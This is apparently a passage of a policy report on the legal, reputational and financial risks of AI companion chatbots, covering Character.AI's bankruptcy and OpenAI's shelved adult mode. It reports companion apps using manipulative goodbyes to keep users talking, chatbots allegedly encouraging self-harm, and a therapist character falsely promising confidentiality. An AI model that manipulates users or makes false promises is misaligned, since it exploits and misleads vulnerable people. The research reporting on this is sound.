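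Adult choice is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A notice every three hours takes very little away from an adult who wants a chatbot as a partner. China's draft was much more intrusive because it required providers to monitor users' emotions whether or not users wanted this. American law can also limit adults' choices indirectly. A company that cannot reliably tell adults from minors, and might owe $10,000 in penalties for each mistake, may find it cheaper to remove romance for everyone. Supporters of strict rules can argue that a lonely or delusional adult may not be choosing freely, but most companion users are neither, and existing laws do not try to distinguish between the two groups.

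Acting against one company at a time also has a practical problem, which Biedscheid raised when he worried that heavy restrictions on Meta would send teenagers to its competitors. Meta's settlement addresses this by making the extra payments depend on rivals accepting similar terms. OpenAI has also said it wants policies that apply to "the entire AI industry". This is a fair point about companions, since a teenager who loses access to one can install another within minutes, though it is also convenient for a defendant.

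## How does a harmful message cost a company outside court?

A company can lose customers, partners, advertising and insurance cover over a harmful message even if no court finds it liable. In experiments, people blamed a company more for an algorithm's mistake when the algorithm had a human name, and said they would criticise and abandon a companion that behaved badly. Disney got Character.AI to remove Disney characters, and some insurers now exclude claims about generative AI. But there is little sign that harmful messages drive users away in large numbers. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half between October 2025 and September 2026, while lawsuits against OpenAI increased.

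### From a private chat to a headline

Most companion conversations are private, so a harmful message does little to a company's reputation until someone publishes it. A user may post a screenshot, a reporter may test the app, or a lawsuit may quote the transcript. In October 2026, nine months after Kentucky sued Character.AI, an unredacted version of the state's complaint became public. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reported the state's allegations that chatbots had encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025. The headline named the company rather than the characters or their creators.

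Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour and noted that Character had since added safety measures. A company can therefore fix a fault and still get bad press for it a year later. The article also included notorious earlier answers from other chatbots, such as advice to put glue on pizza, so one message can embarrass its maker, and perhaps the whole industry, for years.

Once a message is public, customers may cancel, partners may worry about being blamed too, and investors may expect further costs. Staff may not want to work on the product, though a company can also lose staff by being cautious. Character's founders, for example, left Google after it refused to release their earlier chatbot.

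### Why people blame the company

A company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot says. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a bereavement fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) treat the case as a lesson for other companies and warn that those that neglect such faults may also lose trust and market share.

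The public may be more forgiving than the tribunal, at least when the software seems like a mere tool. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 372 adults that a fictional investment firm had lost its customers' money. Each person read that the mistake was made by a financial manager, an algorithm, or an algorithm called Charles. On average, people rated the firm 3.63 after the manager's mistake and 4.25 after the unnamed algorithm's, where a higher score is better. Naming the algorithm Charles removed most of that advantage, lowering the score to 3.74, which was not reliably different from the score after the manager's mistake.

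The researchers also offered participants a chance to win a $5 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to a food charity through the firm. The average donation was $1.57 after the manager's mistake, $2.05 after the algorithm's and $1.60 after Charles's.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to how much of a mind people see in whatever made the mistake. The more it seems able to think and act for itself, the more responsible people hold it, and the worse they think of the brand. Further experiments supported this explanation for algorithms that learn from data, handle subjective tasks or interact with customers. A companion does all three, and it also has a name and speaks in the first person. In an interview for Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advised companies that give a program a name and personality to plan damage control in advance.

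The advertising makes a harmful message more damaging. Replika has called itself "The AI companion who cares". A cruel message from a product sold this way contradicts the main reason for buying it. If a spreadsheet assistant sent one, it would be bizarre, but the spreadsheet would still work.

These experiments involved lost money and offensive advertising, not deaths, and the effect of the name was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). The results make it plausible that the public judges a companion more harshly than other software, but they don't show how much more.

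### What people say they would do

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School (not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character), and his colleagues found that companion apps often gave inadequate or potentially harmful answers to users who disclosed a mental-health crisis. They considered such answers a risk to the brand. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) later measured how people judge a company for a milder fault, a chatbot that tries to stop its user from leaving.

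After chatting with a companion chatbot in one of the researchers' experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit. Others joined in and called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". This led the researchers to test the risks to companies in a separate experiment.

A nationally representative sample of 1,137 American adults read a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona. The user said they were leaving, and the chatbot gave one of six replies. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether they would criticise the app to others, whether they would stop using it, whether the company was liable, and whether it deserved to be sued. The table gives the average ratings. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, which measure the difference from the neutral reply in standard deviations. They appear only where that difference was statistically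 significant. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Chatbot's reply | Would criticise | Would leave | Company liable | Deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.5 | 45.6 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Acts out restraining the user | 67.3 (1.21) | 73.8 (0.96) | 76.0 (0.55) | 37.4 (0.71) |
| Implies that leaving hurts it | 62.1 (1.00) | 70.0 (0.80) | 75.7 (0.56) | 31.0 (0.52) |
| Presses the user to respond | 52.0 (0.65) | 60.2 (0.49) | 60.7 | 20.5 |
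| Complains that it is too soon | 39.2 | 47.9 | 65.8 (0.23) | 16.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 35.6 | 43.0 | 63.8 | 17.2 |

The two most forceful replies badly damaged the app's reputation. They made people much more inclined to complain and leave, but most still did not think the company deserved to be sued. A company could therefore lose many customers over messages that would never lead to a lawsuit.

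The hint about missing something, in the last row, is more troubling. In the team's other experiments, it was the most effective way to keep people talking, and it worked equally well after five minutes or fifteen. Yet it did no measurable damage to the company's reputation. Fear of public blame may therefore discourage companies from obvious manipulation but not from subtler kinds, which the apps already had a reason to use. When the team sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps, 37% of the replies used a manipulative tactic.

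The participants had no relationship with Companiona, and they reported only what they intended to do. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may forgive it a great deal. But a bad answer to a suicidal user is far more serious than a clingy goodbye and would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

### Disney's letter to Character.AI

People may also blame a company that had no part in making the chatbot. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on characters from Disney, Pixar, Star Wars and Marvel films. Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reports that Disney called some of these chatbots sexually exploitative and dangerous to children, and wrote that they were "extraordinarily damaging Disney's reputation and goodwill". MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reports that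 Disney also complained that young people might believe it had licensed and endorsed the chatbots.

Character.AI removed the chatbots after Disney objected, according to the OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025). It did so without a court order, although it is unsettled whether copyright law obliges a platform to remove such chatbots. Disney had a much quicker remedy than a bereaved family because it only had to complain that someone was using its property, not prove that a chatbot had hurt a child.

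Character.AI lost the use of some of the world's best-known characters. The harm to Disney is less clear, because a lawyer's letter is poor evidence that families thought less of the company. Disney later bid for Character.AI's technology, so it apparently didn't object to chatbots in general.

### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google control the main ways to install an app on a phone, so either could damage a companion company faster than most lawsuits could. Google's Play store rules make developers responsible for ensuring that their AI apps do not generate offensive content or content that may exploit children. No developer can guarantee this for every chatbot reply. A strict reading of the rule would let Google remove almost any companion app after one bad message.

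In practice, Apple's and Google's app stores seem fairly lenient. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found both stores still offering apps that make sexualised images of people without their consent. Such apps break the stores' rules much more clearly than a companion that occasionally sends a harmful message.

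Age ratings are another weak control. In 2025, Apple introduced new age bands and required developers to answer more questions about their apps, including about medical or wellness content (MacRumors, 2025). But the ratings still depend on what developers declare. The advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps in 2026 and found that 60% had ratings that allowed minors to use them, according to PPC Land. More than 1,000 of the companion apps on Apple's store had its lowest rating, 4+, including one called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend". Character.AI was rated Teen on Google's store and 17+ on Apple's. Replika's rating on Google's store had dropped from Mature 17+ to Teen.

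Payment companies have sometimes acted more firmly. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020 after a newspaper reported that the site hosted videos of child abuse. In July 2025, the game store Steam removed some adult games because of payment companies' rules. Both cases concerned sexual material, so they suggest a risk for erotic companions but not for affectionate ones. PC Gamer reported that SpaceX acknowledged a similar risk in its share filing, warning that Grok's unrestrained modes could limit the company's ability to distribute or earn money from its products "through certain partners".

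### Advertisers

Many companion apps depend on advertising because well under 5% of their users pay for a subscription, according to PPC Land. Deepsee.io warns advertisers that the whole category is high risk. The company works in this field and so has some interest in the warning, but advertisers need little persuading to keep ads for nappies or breakfast cereal away from sexual conversations.

Advertisers have trouble avoiding companion apps because they mostly exclude apps by name. Of the companion apps that Deepsee.io found on Google's store, 86% had 100,000 downloads or fewer, and new ones appear constantly. Some also have misleading technical labels, such as an AI girlfriend app that carried the identifier of a QR-code scanner. An advertiser can quickly exclude Character.AI but may keep paying for ads in dozens of apps it has never heard of, so bad publicity probably costs a famous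 app more than an obscure one with worse safeguards.

Other companies are bringing more advertising into chatbots. In April 2025 the start-up Kontext raised $10 million to place advertisements inside AI conversations. Its investors evidently expect many advertisers to accept the risk.

### Insurers

A company normally buys general liability insurance to pay for injuries to other people and for its legal defence. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. It would probably apply to a wrongful-death claim over a chatbot.

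The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. According to Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". That wording includes nearly everything a chatbot company does. The exclusion also applies to demands from regulators to investigate AI risks.

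It is not yet clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption of Verisk's wording, but thought other policies might still cover some losses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that some insurers may charge more instead of excluding AI. Others, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, sell separate AI policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

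The insurance exclusions give a company little reason to avoid intimacy in particular, because they apply to generative AI in general. A romantic chatbot and a tool for summarising invoices would lose the same cover. Insurers would create a much better incentive if they examined each product and charged more for dangerous ones, because makers could then save money by adding controls.

### Investors and securities filings

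A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about the main risks to its business. Besides warning about partners, SpaceX told investors that Grok's looser modes could cause reputational damage and a "user or advertiser backlash". According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), the company had reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses.

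SpaceX's $500 million reserve is better evidence than its warning. *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later claims. But American accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss only when the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Still, the reserve is about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was reportedly seeking, and the dispute was over sexualised images, not conversations with companions.

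Srinivasan and Abi note that Microsoft had already warned shareholders in 2018, and Alphabet in 2019, that flawed algorithms could harm their brands. Both companies later invested heavily in chatbots.

An investigation can make investors' concerns more pressing if it comes just before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI was preparing to go public in June 2026 when several states subpoenaed it over possible harm to its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Some of its investors also had doubts about its planned erotic mode. A company in this position may drop a small intimate product just to avoid explaining it to new shareholders.

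### Why a large company has more to lose

A scandal over an intimate feature costs a large company more if it also reduces revenue from other products. Suppose the feature earns $100 million a year and the company's other revenue is $50 billion. A scandal that reduced the other revenue by just 0.2% would cancel out the feature's revenue for the year. With a 10% chance of a scandal each year, the feature would lose money on average if a scandal reduced the other revenue by more than 2%. These figures are invented and ignore the cost of running the feature. A start-up that sold only the companion would have no other revenue to lose.

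SpaceX is an extreme example because it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the loss of market access would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI. If a government blocked the whole company, SpaceX could lose satellite customers because of the output of a chatbot they had never used.

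A damaged reputation can also drive away business customers, who tend to be cautious buyers. In its share filing, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could seriously harm its reputation, however the litigation ended. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thought customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. That dispute didn't involve companions, but a bank or hospital might react similarly if its AI supplier had a scandal over a romantic chatbot.

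A large company might lose more money in a scandal than a start-up would and still stay healthy, while the start-up could lose everything. The large company also has more money to hire lawyers and fix the problem, and its customers have other reasons to stay. Meta and xAI released intimate chatbots even though they had much larger businesses to protect.

### Do customers actually leave?

ChatGPT is the best evidence that harmful messages don't ruin a brand. Its weekly users grew by half during a period that included the lawsuit over the Soelberg killings, the California coordination order and Florida's suit.

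ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the bad publicity. Many people use it mainly for work or study and may not connect the lawsuits with their own use. A loss of trust among American parents might also not show up in a worldwide user count. A better test would be to compare ChatGPT's growth with its rivals' after each major story, or to survey the same people before and after. Still, a 50% rise would be surprising if harmful messages had driven many users away.

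Older cases also suggest that a large company can recover, and that people may keep buying from a company they dislike. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 and is now among the most valuable companies in the world. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the suits against AI companies with those against cigarette makers, but cigarette makers stayed profitable for decades after the public learned that smoking causes cancer.

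The evidence for lasting damage is weak. The consumer experiments were careful, but they measured reactions within minutes, mostly to invented companies. The claims that advertisers will leave Grok or that families think less of Disney come from the companies themselves, in documents written to protect their legal position. Partners have had a more visible effect than ordinary customers, since a single letter from Disney changed what Character.AI offered. A company deciding whether to launch a companion may have more to fear from a few powerful businesses than from a mass boycott.

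## Did legal risk bring down Character.AI?

Legal risk probably hastened Character.AI's failure, but the company could not have covered its costs even without that risk. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It therefore depended on outside money, and its banker told the court that lawsuits and investigations had put buyers off. Character filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In December an investment fund won the auction for the app, after asking for a court order to protect it from claims over past conversations.

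### From a $1 billion valuation to an auction

Former Google researchers founded Character in 2021. Two years later, investors led by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million and valued it at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The founders returned to Google in August 2024 as part of Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character. Character then shifted from building its own models toward adapting models that other developers had openly released. Futurism noted that this saved some money but undercut the promise that had attracted investors. The founders left two months before Megan Garcia filed the first suit over a death, so the litigation cannot explain their departure.

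By August 2025, Character had hired an investment bank to look for a buyer or new funding. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Fortune reported that the company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. The company described its steps as "more conservative than our peers".

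Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain, whose organisation supports similar suits, called the age limit a good first step. But she said it did not change the company's incentives and that adults were vulnerable too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

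A year later, Character filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a workable offer.

Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character's intellectual property. The licence did not include the app or its users' data. Before the bankruptcy, Disney had paid $7.5 million of the price and hired Character's chief executive, and it planned to hire most of the staff. It evidently wanted the technology and the people who had built it, but not the companion business.

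The first bidder for the app itself was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November. Character chose the company's $10 million offer as the opening bid the next day and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

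Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid that Character valued at more than $32 million. Only $24.7 million of this was cash, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Together the two bids came to about 5% of the 2023 valuation, though by 2026 the company no longer had its founders or exclusive use of its technology. In the first week of December, both deals still needed the bankruptcy court's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

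### What the accounts show

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration. The table combines figures from *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 spending figures are monthly averages, calculated from eight-month totals of $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for pay and benefits.

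| Item | Period | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing | 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing | January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Pay and benefits | January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscriptions | January 2024 | $0.6 million |
| Subscriptions | August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising | July 2025 | $0.5 million |
| Advertising | August 2026 | $2.5 million |

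Character spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and pay. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, which was about $4.2 million less than those two expenses, not counting legal fees.

These figures also limit how much of the loss could have come from legal bills. Adams put the operating loss in August at $8 million to $9 million a month. Adding revenue gives total spending of roughly $14 million a month, which leaves $4 million to $5 million for everything besides computing and pay. If all of that had gone to lawyers, legal bills would have been about half the loss. The true share was probably much smaller, because that money also had to cover expenses such as marketing and outside safety services. The estimate is rough because it compares eight-month averages with a single month, and a one-off settlement payment might not count as an operating cost.

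The losses also began before the litigation. In January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, Character earned $0.6 million from subscriptions and had not yet introduced advertising. Its average monthly computing bill that year was more than twenty times that amount. Adams acknowledged that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

Character's popularity added to its losses. It had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of two hours a day on the app. August's revenue came to about 44 cents per monthly user, while computing alone cost about 58 cents. Most users paid nothing, and subscribers who chatted for longer cost more to serve but paid the same fee. Advertising suits heavy use better because longer conversations leave room for more ads, but Character adopted it late.

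### The case for blaming the lawsuits

Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Koebler compared Character with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have repeatedly raised new cash, and with Google and Meta, which can subsidise AI from their advertising. Character had also roughly halved its computing costs in two years, and its advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months. A patient investor might have funded it until it broke even, so it is important to explain why none did.

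Character.AI's investment bank, hired in 2025, approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received one proposal, which the company judged unworkable. Character's banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that those approached liked the product and its devoted users but consistently replied that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). In a separate court filing, Character listed possible litigation liabilities, dealings with regulators and high costs among the reasons it had run out of cash.

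Dunayer's account is the best evidence that legal risk mattered, but he was not a neutral witness. He was trying to persuade the judge that a quick auction would be enough, and that was easier to argue if an earlier search had failed for reasons that more time would not fix. He was also passing on feedback given to a different bank. An investor who doubted that the app would ever make money might have cited the lawsuits as a more polite reason to decline.

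The auction is a rough test of his explanation. Character proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so a buyer could hope to get the app without the old lawsuits, although it would still have to obey the same laws in future. On those terms the app attracted a winning bidder and a backup bidder, and the price more than tripled from the first offer. We would expect this if past legal claims had been deterring buyers. But bankruptcy also let the buyer leave behind debts and unwanted contracts, and the low price would have attracted bargain hunters anyway.

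Legal trouble may also have hurt the company indirectly. Adams reported that many employees had left because they doubted its long-term viability. Both the lawsuits and the monthly losses would have given them reason for doubt.

Character.AI's problem was not a general lack of demand for companions. Companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

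### Did the closure to minors cost too much?

Character's revenue was higher after it closed the app to teenagers than it had ever been before, and the $5.3 million month came nine months after the November 2025 deadline. Legal pressure could still have cost Character far more than its legal bills if it forced the company to give up a large and profitable group of users. Revenue might have grown even faster with teenagers on the app, but the effect is hard to isolate because Character had introduced advertising only a few months before the closure and added in-app purchases soon after it.

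The number of users may have fallen a good deal. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), while Adams put the number at 12 million. These could be figures from before and after the closure, but Adams did not date his, and the sources may have counted users differently. Website traffic does not settle the question either, since *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) gives about 184 million visits a month at the time of the ban, with no comparable later figure.

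Suppose the closure did cut monthly users from 20 million to 12 million, and that those who left would have brought in as much revenue per person as those who stayed. Without the closure, revenue in August 2026 would have been about $8.8 million, still less than the $9.5 million cost of computing and pay. At the same computing cost per user, the extra users would also have raised the computing bill alone to nearly $12 million. Losing unprofitable users can save a company money in the short run, although a shrinking audience makes it harder to attract investors.

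The accounts therefore offer little evidence that the closure caused the bankruptcy. Character's costs had left it dependent on new funding, and legal risk seems to have made that funding much harder to find. A richer owner could have survived both problems, and a solidly profitable company facing the same lawsuits could have kept operating without a rescue.

### Who gets the conversations?

The bankruptcy also exposed a liability that most failed companies do not have. Character's records contained years of intimate conversations, each linked to the user's profile. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general said the records included sexual role-play, confessions to "therapist" characters and the risk scores that Character had assigned to users it flagged. The records covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered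 to minors.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and no training on conversations beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The draft sale contract that Character published in November contained none of the nine (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale.

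Part of the dispute was over what Character's privacy policy promised. The states quoted its statement that the company did not sell personal information. The company replied that the same policy allowed it to transfer data if the business was sold. This matters because, under American bankruptcy law, if the policy in force on the day of filing forbids giving personal data to an unrelated company, a sale that breaks the policy needs a court hearing and advice from an independent privacy ombudsman.

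Character updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "opaque" and asked for the earlier versions, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Character argued that it did not need an ombudsman and could not withstand a long delay. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider appointing one, and on 18 November the US Trustee appointed the privacy expert Lucy Thomson to the role.

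The chatbots had also made promises. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). No lawyer would have approved that promise, but a user might well have believed it, and the states quoted it to the court.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November favoured the buyer. It required a court order allowing the conversations to be transferred without asking users for consent again, and a finding that the buyer was not liable for anything that happened between users and the chatbots before the sale. Character's assurances about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

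Character had a reasonable reply to some of this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It explained that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the app and needed the records so that users could continue their conversations. Without that history, an adult attached to a character could lose the relationship. The company also promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer.

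That argument is much weaker for people who had stopped using the app. There were over 21 million American accounts but only 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least nine million of those accounts were inactive in a typical month. The buyer did not need former users' conversations to keep the service going, and it could have asked for consent when someone logged in again. Former users were also the least likely to hear about the sale. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Character proposed to inform its 163 million current and past users through blog posts and links in the app, not by mail. The promise about minors also has a gap, because a child who had claimed to be an adult would probably still be listed as one in the records.

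Deleting a child's conversations would not necessarily remove them from a model already trained on them. The states therefore asked Shannon to exclude from the sale any models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the commission ordered the diet company WW International to destroy any algorithms built with data the company had improperly collected from children under 13. A similar order against Character could take away much of what the buyer was paying for. Character told the buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the court could at least ask which models were trained on children's conversations.

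## What have the large AI companies decided, and why?

Most large AI companies refuse to offer erotic chatbots, but few have given up emotional intimacy. OpenAI announced an erotic mode for adults in October 2025 and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after advisers, staff and investors objected. Microsoft ruled out erotic chatbots, and Anthropic and Google forbid erotic use of their models. Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers but not from adults, while xAI built sexualised companions for paying users. Legal risk helps explain OpenAI's decision, but so do an unreliable age check and a shift towards business customers. Publicly, OpenAI cited research and other priorities, not lawsuits.

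### OpenAI's "adult mode"

In August 2025 Sam Altman said in an interview that he was proud of how rarely OpenAI gave in to short-term temptations, such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) pointed out the contrast in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. Altman had used the avatar as an example of raising revenue at the expense of OpenAI's long-term goals, and critics soon said much the same about erotica. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, though, because written erotica that an adult asks for differs from an avatar designed to keep people hooked.

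Altman's stated reason was that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". According to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, he also said the company could now do this safely because it had improved its age limits and its handling of users in distress.

Others saw a financial motive. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quotes a specialist who thought that ChatGPT's subscriptions earned little and that erotica would bring in quick money. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its erotica plan amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

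Altman surprised OpenAI's staff by posting the announcement without telling them first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and its members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the new mode. One member pointed to users who had taken their own lives after growing intensely attached to ChatGPT, and said the mode could become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already made clear to the council that it meant to go ahead.

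The warning was a judgement about risk and did not come from a trial. Those who gave it feared that a sexual relationship would deepen a user's attachment, and that an attached user in a crisis would take a bad reply more seriously. In the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots, conversations continued for longer after romantic messages, which is consistent with the first fear but does not prove it.

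OpenAI had planned to limit the mode to text at first, without erotic images, voice or video. According to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, a spokesperson described the content as closer to "smut" than to pornography and said OpenAI was training its models to discourage exclusive bonds with the chatbot. The company also brought in mental-health specialists and set up a team to study the effects on young people.

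OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers had difficulty making them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse.

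Filtering out only abusive sexual content is harder than banning all sexual content. A blanket ban can rely largely on vocabulary, but an acceptable scene and an abusive one may use nearly the same words. The difference may be a character's age or a refusal that the user mentioned fifty messages earlier.

Some employees also doubted that erotica served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some investors had asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

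The investors' estimate looks reasonable. Companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $600 million a year. OpenAI had just announced $110 billion in new investment, so even capturing that whole market would have made little difference to it. Demand could be larger than those apps' revenue suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a counselling company's survey of 1,012 American adults, in which nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. But the larger YouGov survey of May 2026 implied that about one online adult in forty had recently used a chatbot for romantic chat.

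OpenAI missed its December launch date for ChatGPT's adult mode and then the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, saying that it had more important upgrades to work on and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. At that point it still intended to release the mode.

By 25 March OpenAI had shelved adult mode with no new release date. It told the *Financial Times* that it first wanted "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". It also said it was refocusing on other products, which TechSpot noted was the same reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had discussed scrapping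 the mode entirely.

OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan as of the start of December 2026. In early September, the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Twelve million minors

OpenAI intended to keep minors out of erotic conversations mainly with software that predicts a user's age, without asking everyone for an identity document. At one stage of testing, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI estimated internally that roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that error rate about 12 million of them could have had access.

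Not all of those minors would have looked for erotica, and the software may have improved after that test. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10%, which would mean 10 million minors if it applied to the same group. Even a much lower rate would let in many minors. A system that misjudged 1% of them would let in a million, and one that misjudged one in 10,000, far better than anything OpenAI reported, would let in 10,000.

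OpenAI could have caught more minors by treating every doubtful user as a child, but that would also have blocked more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to Axios, which leaves around 800 million adults after excluding minors. If a stricter setting wrongly blocked 5% of them, 40 million adults would have had to prove their age or go without access.

The legal exposure could also have exceeded the likely revenue. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its existing suit against OpenAI. If 1% of the 12 million minors lived in Florida and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.2 billion, about twice what all companion apps were earning in a year. A court might count violations differently, and OpenAI could argue that an honest mistake about age was not deceptive. But that defence would be awkward for a company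 that knew its error rate before the launch.

### The argument from adult autonomy

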